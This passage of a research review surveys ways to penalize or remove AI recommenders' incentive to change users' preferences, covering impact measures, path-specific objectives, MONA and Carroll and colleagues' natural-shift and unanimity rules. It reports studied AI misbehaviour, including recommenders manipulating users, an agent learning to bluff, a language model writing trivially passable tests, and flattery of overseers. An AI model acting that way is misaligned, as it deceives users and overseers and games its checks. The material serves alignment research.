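Taking the absolute value of each difference before adding would turn −5 and −10 into 5 and 10. The objective would then no longer simplify to a weighted sum of three engagement scores.

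D also leaves out any item the user doesn't pick. Suppose a user would naturally value true crime at 2 and gardening at 3, but a recommender shows only true crime until the user values gardening at 0. Every item the user picks is worth 2 by both sets of tastes, so D is 0 even though the user has lost interest in a favorite subject. Averaging the absolute difference in value over the whole catalog would include this loss. If half the catalog is gardening, the average is 1.5.

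### Changes that cancel out

Kanwal and Tran limit the gap between averages. Opposite changes cancel out in this gap whichever distance the designer picks, as they do in a comparison with a control group. The table compares this gap with two alternatives.

| | Everyone would be at 4; the system moves half to 2 and half to 6 | Half would be at 2 and half at 6; the system swaps them |
|---|---|---|
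| Distance between averages | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance between groups | 2 | 0 |
| Average of each person's own distance | 2 | 4 |

Only the last measure registers both changes, but it requires a prediction of each person's natural taste, and random variation can inflate it. Suppose a person left alone is equally likely to end up at 2 or 6. Two separate simulations of that person without the system would differ by 2 on average. The Wasserstein distance would correctly be 0, because the probabilities are the same in both simulations. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits changes that nobody can predict, while the individual measure suits changes that a good model can predict.

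### Whether a person could go back

If the reachability measures for robots were applied to people's preferences, they would instead count unreachability as the harm, meaning how hard it is for a person to return to the view they would otherwise hold. If returning takes ten weeks and each week multiplies reachability by 0.99, the penalty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.1. If the person can't return, the penalty is 1.

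In the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, reachability describes which states the agent can get to. Applied directly here, it would describe how easily the system could persuade the person to return to their earlier preferences. A more persuasive system could do this more easily, so it would get a lower penalty for the same influence. The designer should instead measure how easily the person could change back without the system, for example by reading or talking to friends.

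Even then, the formula assumes the best possible route. A man who could leave a sect by reading one particular book counts as free to leave, even if he no longer wants to open it. The same applies to people who kept following accounts they had found through X's algorithm, since they could have unfollowed them at any time.

If a state of mind includes memories, the penalty again ignores the size of the change, just as it was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Viewers can't return to never having watched a video unless they forget it, so the penalty is 1 whether the video taught them a catchy song or drew them into a cult. Any further influence after the first video adds nothing to the penalty.

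Relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach, doesn't solve this. In every state the person could have reached without the video, they have no memory of it, so all of those states are now out of reach, whatever else the video did.

A designer can leave out memories and record only interests. Suppose a person has ten interests, each of which they can keep or lose for good. Losing one puts half of all possible combinations out of reach, losing two puts 3/4 out of reach, and losing three puts 7/8 out of reach. The fourth loss adds only 1/16 to the penalty. Because each loss adds less than the one before, the penalty gives a system that has already destroyed several interests little reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which would help protect the interests people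 care about most.

In a related proposal, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system that is unsure what someone wants should favor actions that preserve the person's "empowerment", meaning how much control they have over what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out that a measure of total control can stay the same when one option replaces another. A recommender that replaced someone's interest in politics with an interest in watches might leave the total unchanged. Relative reachability would register the loss because it checks each state separately.

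### Whether a person could still pursue other aims

Attainable utility would measure how well a person could achieve each of many aims, whether or not they currently have those aims. Suppose someone has four free hours in the evening and could use them to play the piano, go running or see friends. If each aim is worth one point per free hour, and an app's autoplay takes up three of the hours, the value of every aim falls from 4 to 1, and the penalty is 3. If the person instead stops wanting to play the piano and starts wanting to run, they could still do either, so the penalty is 0.

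This measure counts lost time, money, skill or health as harm, but not a change in what a person wants. It could detect harm from compulsive viewing even if the viewer's tastes stayed the same, but it would allow a great deal of persuasion. A designer could define "could achieve" to include motivation, so that someone who no longer likes the piano counts as less able to learn it. But then every change of preference would reduce the person's measured ability to achieve some goal, and the measure would become another way of measuring the distance between preferences.

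Turner and colleagues penalize an AI's gains in ability as well as its losses, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. That reason doesn't apply to the user. A language course that opens up new aims for a student shouldn't incur a penalty, so for people it makes more sense to count only losses.

### How heavy the penalty should be

A weight that is too small leaves manipulation worthwhile, and one that is too large stops the system from doing anything useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range between these can be very narrow. For example, suppose a recommender has three policies:

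| Policy | Reward | Shift in preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0 | 0 |
| Good recommendations | 10 | 4 |
| Manipulation | 14 | 6 |

Manipulation scores highest at any penalty weight below 2, good recommendations between 2 and 2.5, and random items above 2.5. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent is effective. Lindner and colleagues reply that fixed steps can skip the useful range. A designer who tries 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 would get random items from the first three weights and manipulation from the last.

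There may also be no weight at which good recommendations score highest. This happens if the distance misses part of the harm, so that manipulation counts as a shift of 5. Lindner and colleagues give a physical example, an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of its waste. If the reaction with the least waste is toxic, a light penalty leads the system to produce poison and a heavy one leads it to shut down the plant. A distance that measures only the size of a change in preferences has the same weakness, since it can't distinguish a new passion for gambling from an equally strong one for gardening.

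A fixed limit on the shift is easier to set in this example. A limit of 4 allows good recommendations and forbids manipulation, even if the measured shift from manipulation is only 5. But the limit has to apply to each person, because if it applies to the average, the system could manipulate 80% of users and show random items to the rest. The average shift would then be 4 and the average reward 11.2, which is more than the reward from good recommendations.

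Researchers have mostly set the penalty's weight by trial or by convention. Krakovna and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 300 against a hidden safety score, while Carroll and colleagues used equal weights. Turner and colleagues gave their weight, λ, a clearer meaning by dividing the penalty by everything the agent could still achieve if it did nothing. Losing all of that brings a penalty of exactly λ. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which made every other aim unachievable, so the agent never reached it when λ was above 1. Their default was 0.67. A distance with a fixed maximum, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, would let the weight be interpreted in a similar way for preferences, whereas the straight-line distance has no maximum.

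The self-adjusting weight of Overman and Bayati avoids this choice but requires someone to observe the harm. They prove that the method tolerates random errors and limited delays in the reports of harm, but long delays weaken the guarantee considerably. With weekly steps and reports that arrive a year late, the delay can still add 0.1 to the guaranteed limit on the rate of harm after ten years.

Harm to preferences raises a worse problem, because the errors wouldn't be random. A user whose preferences the system has changed may honestly report that all is well. If the target rate and step size are both 0.1, a year of such weekly reports lowers the penalty's weight by 0.52. The penalty therefore becomes lighter as the system wins users over more thoroughly. A platform could instead adjust the weight using the measured difference between its users and a control group. This wouldn't rely on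 users' verdicts, but it would calibrate the amount of influence rather than the harm.

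## Can the incentive be removed instead of penalizing the change?

A penalty leaves the system's incentive to change a person's preferences in place and is meant to outweigh it. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed removing the incentive instead. They compute the reward as if the person's preferences had followed a default course, whatever the system did. Changing the preferences then adds nothing to the reward, so the designer doesn't need to add a penalty or choose its weight.

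The method is for parts of the world that Farquhar and colleagues call "delicate", meaning both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate attempts to change them). A person's political beliefs may be both. There may be no ethical way to rank beliefs, and even if there were, people might not trust engineers to write the ranking. Other things aren't delicate. For example, a designer may know exactly what video bandwidth costs and can subtract that cost from the reward.

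### Cutting one route to the reward

The method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For a recommender, a simple diagram contains two routes to the reward:

- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → the user's later tastes → clicks

A recommendation can earn clicks because it suits the user's tastes or because it changes them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram allows an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass but has no incentive to do so, because nothing he does affects the weather. The user's tastes do lie on such a path, so a recommender can have an incentive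 to change them.

The path-specific objective counts only the reward that arrives by other routes. For each action the system could take, the computation runs as follows:

1. Predict how the user's tastes would develop if the system took a default action instead.
2. Predict everything else as it would follow from the action under consideration, but use the default tastes wherever tastes make a difference.
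3. Add up the reward in this mixed world. The system picks the action with the highest total.

The table applies this to the true-crime example, where each week's engagement equals the user's taste. It gives four-week totals for two possible defaults.

| Policy | Ordinary reward | Default: taste rises by 0.5 a week | Default: taste stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full push (+1) | 23 | 13 | 8 |
| No push | 13 | 13 | 8 |
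| Cancelling push (−0.5) | 8 | 13 | 8 |

With the ordinary reward, the full push scores highest. With either default, all three policies score the same, because the default taste is the same whatever the system does. Even the starting taste is harmless as a default here, although a penalty based on it rewarded the system for cancelling the natural rise in the user's taste. The system also gains nothing by pulling a changed taste back to where it would have been. Krueger and colleagues had already pointed out that having no incentive to change preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to change them, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

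But a tie gives the system no reason to avoid changing the user's taste. Suppose a studio pays the platform 0.1 points for each week it promotes a series, and the promotion pushes the user's taste by 1. The payment doesn't depend on the user's taste, so the objective counts it. The full push now scores 13.4, compared with 13 for no push. A penalty with an inaction baseline and a weight of 2 would still prevent the push.

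### The default is a baseline under another name

The three defaults that Farquhar and colleagues suggest (a trusted policy, an assumed drift or a fixed state) correspond to the baselines for a penalty. A designer who can't say what a user would have wanted without the system therefore has the same problem when removing the incentive as when penalizing the change.

However, a mistake in the default has different consequences than it would with a penalty. Suppose the system chooses each week between a true-crime video and a gardening video, and the user's taste for gardening stays at 3.2. If the default correctly has the user's taste for true crime rising to 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 over four weeks, the system recommends gardening for two weeks and then true crime. If the default holds that taste at 2, the system recommends gardening all month, even though the user would prefer true crime in the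 last two weeks. The user gets worse recommendations, but the system has no reason to change the user's taste to match the mistaken default, whereas a penalty would give it one.

This protection works only if the system cannot affect the default. Otherwise, the system could gain by influencing the clicks that the designer uses to estimate the default, as with the baseline of the 2022 penalty.

The designer also has to decide when the default begins. The formal version recomputes it at each decision, starting from the person's current state. Once the system has changed someone, the default therefore starts from the changed person, as the stepwise baseline does.

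### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a small simulation. An agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts and 1 for reaching it afterwards. The ice cream melts if the agent takes the long path, and a person is blocking the short one. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short path.

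The person's position is the delicate state. To judge the results, the researchers also computed an "oracle" score, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 points for barging.

| Agent | Behavior | Reward | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 0.9 |

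The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing on it, so it gains nothing by barging. The agent with random actions sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short path because the person's current position is the new starting point. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since an agent that still took the long path would get a lower oracle score. But the same agent would have no reason to pull the person out of the river, even if the environment allowed it.

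Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary penalty for barging could have solved this example. They kept the example simple to show how the objective works, and intend the method for cases where nobody can write the right penalty.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests the method in two small games. In one, a player who is either strong or weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to bluff by defending even when weak. When the researchers removed its ability to influence the opponent's decision during training, it learned to defend only when strong.

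In the other game, the agent knows a number that its partner has to guess, and it earns points only through the partner's guess. With that route removed, the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method rules out teaching, persuasion and coordination along with deception. Their alternative checks each new policy for deception and rejects only the deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a definition of deception that a program can check, and comparable definitions for bad changes of preference are much harder to write.

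### The recommendation simulation

Farquhar and colleagues ran their second experiment in the simulation mentioned earlier, which Krueger and colleagues had built. Its 10 types of user grow more interested in whichever of 10 types of article they see. Neural networks predicted which article each user would click, and users who got good recommendations visited more often.

Every 10 steps, the training program replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. A network that had made its users more predictable scored better and was more likely to be copied, so the selection could favor changing users even though each network learned only from its immediate predictions.

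The path-specific version instead selected networks by how well each would have done if users' interests had followed a default course. The researchers tried all three defaults, with a random recommender as the trusted policy, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommender default doing slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks are much smaller than the 30% loss of engagement under the 2022 recommender penalty, but the two simulations have different users and incentives, so the comparison is rough.

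The objective slowed the drift but didn't stop it. In this simulation, even a random recommender causes some drift, and an accurate one causes more. Removing the incentive can't prevent this drift, because it is a by-product of doing the task well.

The researchers also had to decide what to protect. They treated interests as delicate but allowed the system to increase users' loyalty to the platform, reasoning that good service may fairly earn it. The objective therefore had no appreciable effect on how loyalty changed. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, though, people valued the platform less after four weeks away. Loyalty can be a preference that the platform produced, and some designers would want to treat it as delicate too.

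### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call the missing condition stability. A state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes people type a file's name before deleting it prevents accidents but not sabotage. The path-specific objective suits systems like these, which withstand accidents and need protection only from deliberate attack.

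A comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, illustrates the difference with posts about cats and pandas. The recommender offers five links in a row, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat link. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda link, but if they do, the post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. The table gives the average number of clicks, including for a case in which the first panda link is more attractive.

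| Five links about | Actual clicks | Clicks if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas, 40% click the first | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Pandas, 60% click the first | 3.00 | 1.38 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas whether the first panda link attracts 40% or 60% of users. A path-specific one ignores the fondness that the first post creates, so it shows cats at 40%. At 60% it shows pandas for their immediate appeal, and the user's opinion changes just as much as under the ordinary recommender.

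A path-specific recommender would show a user the content they already find most interesting. This is harmless if the content is about pandas, but Farquhar and colleagues raise the possibility that what interests a user most would also radicalize them.

Whether people's preferences are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions and most can think critically. They add that one example can disprove stability, but that proving it seems hard. The experiment on X gives at least some reason for caution, because switching on the algorithm shifted some users' political opinions. The study did not establish that shifting those opinions helped the algorithm meet its objective. If it didn't help, a path-specific objective would not have prevented the shift.

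### A world that no experiment can produce

To compute the objective, a designer has to know what a user would do after seeing the recommended videos if they still had the tastes of someone who hadn't seen them. No experiment can produce such a user, because people in a control group haven't seen the recommended videos, and people in a treatment group have tastes that the videos may have changed.

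Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, under which experiments can't in general identify effects along only some causal routes beyond a single time step. The problem arises when the same event lies on both a permitted route and a forbidden one. Suppose a good recommendation brings the user back next week. The return visit earns clicks directly, which should count, but it also exposes the user to more videos that change their tastes, and clicks gained that way should not count. An experimenter can cause or prevent the visit, but can't keep its direct effect on clicks while removing its effect on tastes.

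A simulation can remove the incentive because the program can compute the two routes separately. The result then depends on the simulator's assumptions, which designers can't check against real data, even on average. Designers also have to draw the causal diagram and at least partly observe the delicate state, both of which are hard when that state consists of beliefs and tastes.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) give an example of how a learned model can go wrong here. A mobile game matches new players with a stronger opponent, who carries either a sword or a flashier, more expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but players who lose to the mace overrate it and buy it. The designer therefore computes expected purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

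A player who loses to the mace also learns something about how to use one, and the designer has not protected this knowledge. In the training data, knowledge of maces and a high opinion of them always occur together, so a model can predict purchases equally well from either. If the model relies on the knowledge, restoring the old ranking makes no difference, and the system keeps matching players against the mace.

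One of the proposal's authors replied that a system with no incentive to influence people can still do so as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. His case is a thought experiment, but it is easy to see how it could arise in a recommender. Someone who comes to like true crime also learns the names of its presenters and series, and a model could easily use that knowledge as a proxy for the taste.

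### Frozen preferences, swapped users and short horizons

Several related methods also try to remove the incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues treat this frozen preference model as a path-specific objective with a fixed state.

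In the Overcooked example, a robot scored by a person's starting preferences could gain by keeping the person away from the onions, because the person's actual preferences still determined what they did. The path-specific objective removes this incentive by using the default preferences to predict the person's behavior as well as to score the outcome. In that calculation, handling an onion never changes what the person likes, so the robot has no preference change to prevent.

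A frozen model can also contain the influence it should leave out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that designers commonly fit such models to past clicks, which depend on how people reacted to what they saw. If earlier users clicked more after one conspiracy video drew them in, the model may predict the same for the next user. Carey and colleagues suggested training the model on one post per user, or assuming that posts don't affect one another. But according to the comment that introduced the pandas, the assumption is false in practice, and using one post per user leaves much less data to learn from.

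Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner between groups of users during training. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. This worked well in their simplest tests but not in the recommendation simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that simulation, swapping reduced the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end. They explain that swapping slows learning at first but eventually makes the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders cause more drift. Swapping also weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners eventually return to the same users.

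Another option is to make the system short-sighted, like the myopic recommenders described earlier, which removes its incentive to influence a user's future tastes. But Carroll and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that a short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. In their clickbait example, misleading headlines bring a higher immediate reward but make users lose faith in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They add that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

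It is also surprisingly hard to make an agent short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward now and raises it at the next step, so a short-sighted agent should never cooperate. One standard algorithm, set to ignore all future reward, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates right after cooperating, when its reward is higher because of the previous step. The algorithm wrongly attributed that higher reward to the current action.

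The main recent follow-up is by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. Their system looks only one step ahead, but its reward has two parts:

reward = immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

Any foresight therefore comes from the overseer. The researchers use the same kind of causal diagram to prove that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that was graded with those tests during training. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

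*MONA* tests its method on coding, loan decisions and a small gridworld, not on people's preferences, and there seems to be no published test of a path-specific objective on real users. MONA's method could be applied to a recommender by having an overseer judge what each recommendation will do for the user over the coming months. The overseer would have to judge this without seeing what happened to the user, because approval based on real outcomes can bring back the incentive for long-term manipulation.

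The system also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step, for instance by giving a flattering answer. This matters most for chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings, because the overseer is then the person whose preferences the designer wants to protect.

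## Does a natural-change baseline stop bad influence, and does it block good influence?

Suppose a designer knew exactly how each person's preferences would develop without the system. The designer could penalize departures from that course or, as the path-specific objective does, score outcomes as if preferences had followed it. Carroll and colleagues show in a 2024 paper that such scoring can still reward the system for pushing people toward lives they don't want, and that stricter rules tend to rule out good influence too.

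### The man who wanted to be a poet

They call the objective the natural-shifts reward. In their dynamic-reward model it is

natural-shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

The formula rates each event as the person would have rated it at that time without the system. When chance is involved, the formula averages over the preferences the person might have had.

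The example that defeats it comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in a version that Carroll and colleagues adapted. A man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. If it does, he will find that he dislikes the life, and will rate each step of it at −10. Suppose that for now he rates each step of a poet's life at +10 and his present life at 0. Ten steps then add up as follows:

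| Whose ratings count | Derek stays as he is | Derek lives as a poet |
|---|---|---|
| Derek as he would be without the system | 0 | +100 |
| Derek as he is at the time | 0 | −100 |

Left alone, Derek would have gone on dreaming about poetry, so his natural preferences favor making him a poet. The system follows those preferences, but becoming a poet changes him so that he no longer has them. This change is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted, not something the system is trying to cause, and the objective leaves out how he feels about that life once he has it.

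The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues probably has the same weakness, because Derek's new life earns its reward directly, not through his new preferences. The 2022 recommender objective also fails if its weights are equal. Each step as a poet scores −10 by Derek's current tastes and +10 by both his initial and his natural ones, so the total is positive, which is better than the 0 he gets by staying where he is. A limit on the gap between his actual and natural preferences would catch the change, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

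Clickbait produces a similar result. Without the system's influence, a user would keep trusting headlines and prefer the misleading ones. The natural-shifts reward therefore favors clickbait at every step, no matter how disillusioned the real user becomes.

Whether Derek's case is a failure is partly a matter of opinion. He knew that poetry might not make him happy, and plenty of people choose a hard calling despite that risk. Carroll and colleagues label the outcome undesirable but add that readers may object to their labels.

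### Allowing no influence at all

Their stricter rule makes the absence of influence a condition. The system maximizes the person's satisfaction at each moment, but only among policies that meet the requirement

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under the policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … if the system does nothing)

In the true-crime example, the user's taste would have to be exactly 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 in the four weeks. A push of 0.01 breaks the rule just as a full push does. When the natural course is uncertain, the probabilities have to match too. If the user had a 10% chance of taking up gardening in week three without the system, the chance must still be 10% with it running.

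This protects Derek, because making him a poet changes what he wants. But it leaves the system very little to do. A recommender could still choose between two videos if both would leave the user's taste where it would have been with no video. If every video has some effect of its own, the recommender can meet the condition only by recommending nothing.

In all five of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this rule was inaction. The examples make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because in four of them the system's only alternative to the default changes the person. A real assistant also does tasks that presumably leave people's preferences alone, such as converting currencies and finding train times.

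A designer could loosen the condition to allow small departures from the baseline, which is close to the influence budget that Kanwal and Tran propose. Somebody would then have to decide how much influence is acceptable, which was unnecessary under the exact rule.

### Requiring every set of preferences to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an alternative that permits influence when nobody could object to it, including the person as they might become. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have,

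expected reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ

Inaction always passes because it ties with itself. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other improves on by one set of preferences without being worse by another.

The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the system can persuade to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but both before and after the choice would rate either career above staying undecided. The rule therefore lets the system persuade Taylor, while the stricter rule would require it to leave Taylor undecided. Which career Taylor ends up with is arbitrary, though, because the rule allows both and neither is better according to every set of preferences.

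Another advantage is that the rule doesn't require comparing different sets of preferences on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, the same person rates them at 25 and 20. A system that maximizes the sum of satisfaction at each moment would influence the person, because 20 points a step is more than 5. The unanimous rule forbids the influence because both sets of preferences favor being left alone by 5 points.

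The idea resembles a test from the debate about nudges, which are changes in how an institution presents a choice in order to steer people. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could make people approve of it, and suggested that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues extend this test from those two points of view to every point of view a person could reach.

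The extension makes the rule very cautious. The table shows what each objective favors in the five examples, including Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who wants to be nudged to exercise only after she has exercised.

| Example | Natural-shifts reward | No influence allowed | Unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
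| Derek | Make him a poet | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Clickbait | Show clickbait | Show ordinary news | Show ordinary news |
| Diana | Don't nudge | Don't nudge | Don't nudge |
| A man who drinks too little water | Make him worry | Leave him alone | Make him worry |

(In the clickbait example, ordinary news counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.)

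Diana's case shows why the unanimous rule so often permits nothing. If she objects to the nudges when she is tired, that is enough to block them, however glad of them she would be afterwards. The rule would also block most education, because a bored pupil can usually object to the lesson.

The number of possible objections also grows with the system's power. The rule takes into account every set of preferences that *any* policy could produce, including policies the system will never follow. Suppose a very persuasive chatbot could turn Taylor into someone who despises steady work. That Taylor would rate both careers below being stuck, so the rule would forbid the chatbot to give career advice. A less persuasive chatbot that couldn't change Taylor this way would be allowed to give it. Adding the judgment of a wiser, better-informed Taylor wouldn't help, because each added point of view can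 only rule out more policies.

The last row of the table is the only one of the five cases in which the unanimous rule permits influence. The man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, and he always falls one short of his target. The system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences he could have. Yet he used to rate his days at −1, and with a higher target and more anxiety he now rates them at −5.

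The rule allows this because it uses each set of preferences only to evaluate how much he drinks, without considering whether he would rather have his old preferences or the new, anxious ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent people's wishes about how their own preferences change, and suggest extending it. They call the water example implausible, which is fair, but frightening people for their own good is a familiar method in health campaigns.

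They write that if nothing a system can do passes the unanimous rule, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it. That may be reasonable advice for a video feed, but it is harder to accept for a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

### When the natural course is harmful

All these rules use inaction as the standard. Suppose a man's urge to gamble is at 2 and will rise by 1 a week if nobody intervenes, reaching 6 after four weeks. A system can keep it at 2 by steering him toward other things. The table gives the total penalty for each choice, using the absolute difference between the urge and each baseline.

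| Baseline | Leave him alone | Hold the urge at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | 10 | 0 |
| Preferences without the system | 0 | 10 |
| Preferences had the system skipped its latest action | 0 | 4 |

Both inaction baselines count helping the man as impact and his slide into addiction as no impact. The starting-state baseline would keep a law student from discovering geology. It works better in this case, but only because someone recorded the man's preferences before the slide began. If they had recorded an urge of 6, the penalty would discourage his recovery.

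An inaction baseline can penalize a system for good influence even when the system isn't trying to help. Suppose a man spends his evenings on a chess app and gambles less as a result. The app loses points every week because he hasn't developed the urge to gamble that he would have had without it. It could reduce the penalty by showing him casino advertisements.

The usual reason for presuming that change is bad is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That is true of a kitchen but much less true of a mind, which advertisers, classmates and addictive products have helped to shape.

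Kanwal and Tran collect several traditions that reject the presumption for preferences. Public health treats the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and therefore as a legitimate target for intervention. Bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those that arise from coercion or illness. Feminist and critical race scholars argue that inequality shapes what people want from work, care and risk, so nobody can take those wants at face value. Without the AI system, a woman who has learned not to ask for a raise might never want to ask for one. If the system helped her become more confident, an inaction baseline would count that confidence as a side effect.

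### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction can also do harm quickly. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem at every moment of the drive. The ordinary inaction baseline has it too if the system takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

Similar moments occur in conversations, where doing nothing means the chatbot falls silent mid-session. If a user has just described a panic attack, a stepwise baseline compares every possible reply with no reply, so the more a reply calms the user, the larger the measured impact. If the user moved to the chatbot from a human therapist, the ordinary inaction baseline describes a patient who lost their therapist and got no replacement.

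Minds may also be sensitive to small acts. For example, a teacher's passing remark can lead a student into medicine. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which a system needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. A workable penalty weight is hard to find in sensitive surroundings, but this is a serious problem only if typical actions have large later effects, because a system can avoid atypical actions and still work.

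A chatbot's typical action is answering a question, and urging someone to leave their husband is presumably atypical. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reassurance about ordinary replies, since eight weeks of covert argument hardly moved average opinion. But average opinion can stay nearly the same even if a rare remark changes one person's life.

### When changing the person is the task

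Tutors and therapists fail if they leave people unchanged. A penalty on changing preferences still allows this work but makes weaker versions of it more attractive. Suppose a full course of therapy earns 10 points and shifts the patient's preferences by 4, while a short course earns 5 and shifts them by 1. With a penalty weight of 2, the full course scores 2 and the short one scores 3, so the system chooses the short course.

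One remedy is to compare the system with something other than inaction, such as Kanwal and Tran's human tutor. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Another remedy is to penalize only losses, such as interests a person no longer has.

The next table shows how the human reference and the one-sided penalty would treat three made-up systems if a human in the same role (a tutor, a therapist or a casino host) would cause the same kind of change as the system, but 1 point less of it.

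| System | Change compared with no system | Penalty against a human in the same role | Penalty on lost interests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geology tutor | Interest in geology rises by 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Therapy chatbot | Wish to avoid crowds falls by 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Casino app | Wish to gamble rises by 4 | 1 | 0 |

Neither remedy distinguishes the casino app from the tutor. The human reference allows whatever influence people in that role normally have, even if it is harmful. It also penalizes an AI for doing more good than those people do. If a chatbot relieved twice as much fear as a human therapist does, the penalty would apply to half of the relief.

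The one-sided penalty does worst on the therapy chatbot, but only because of how the change is described. The penalty is 4 if the designer records that a patient has lost the wish to avoid crowds, but 0 if the designer records the same change as gaining a willingness to join them. To choose between these descriptions, the designer must already know which direction is the improvement. This was much easier in Tong and colleagues' simulation, where freeing a person from a water vat was plainly a gain.

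A designer can also exempt the changes that the task is meant to produce. The tutor may then raise a student's interest in geology without penalty, while any effect on the student's politics is still penalized. This fits how people usually think about teachers, but the maker of the casino app could exempt the wish to gamble by the same reasoning, so someone other than the maker has to approve the exemptions. An exemption also covers a kind of change regardless of how the system causes it, so the tutor could raise interest in geology by shaming students who prefer history.

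Schools and health services face the same questions and answer them without a formula. Kanwal and Tran note that educators and democratic theorists have long considered institutions responsible for developing fairness, self-control and tolerance. Those institutions are accountable to parents, voters and professional bodies. A list of exemptions for an AI tutor would need some comparable source of authority.

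### Can a penalty stay neutral about values?

Impact measures were appealing at first largely because they seemed to avoid such judgments. A designer who can't write down human values could still tell a system not to change the world much. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it is hard for one measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work.

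Shah's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. If people had cared intensely about remaining better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that ignores values has to give both cases the same penalty, so a penalty heavy enough to stop AlphaGo in the imagined world would also stop it in ours, where it was harmless.

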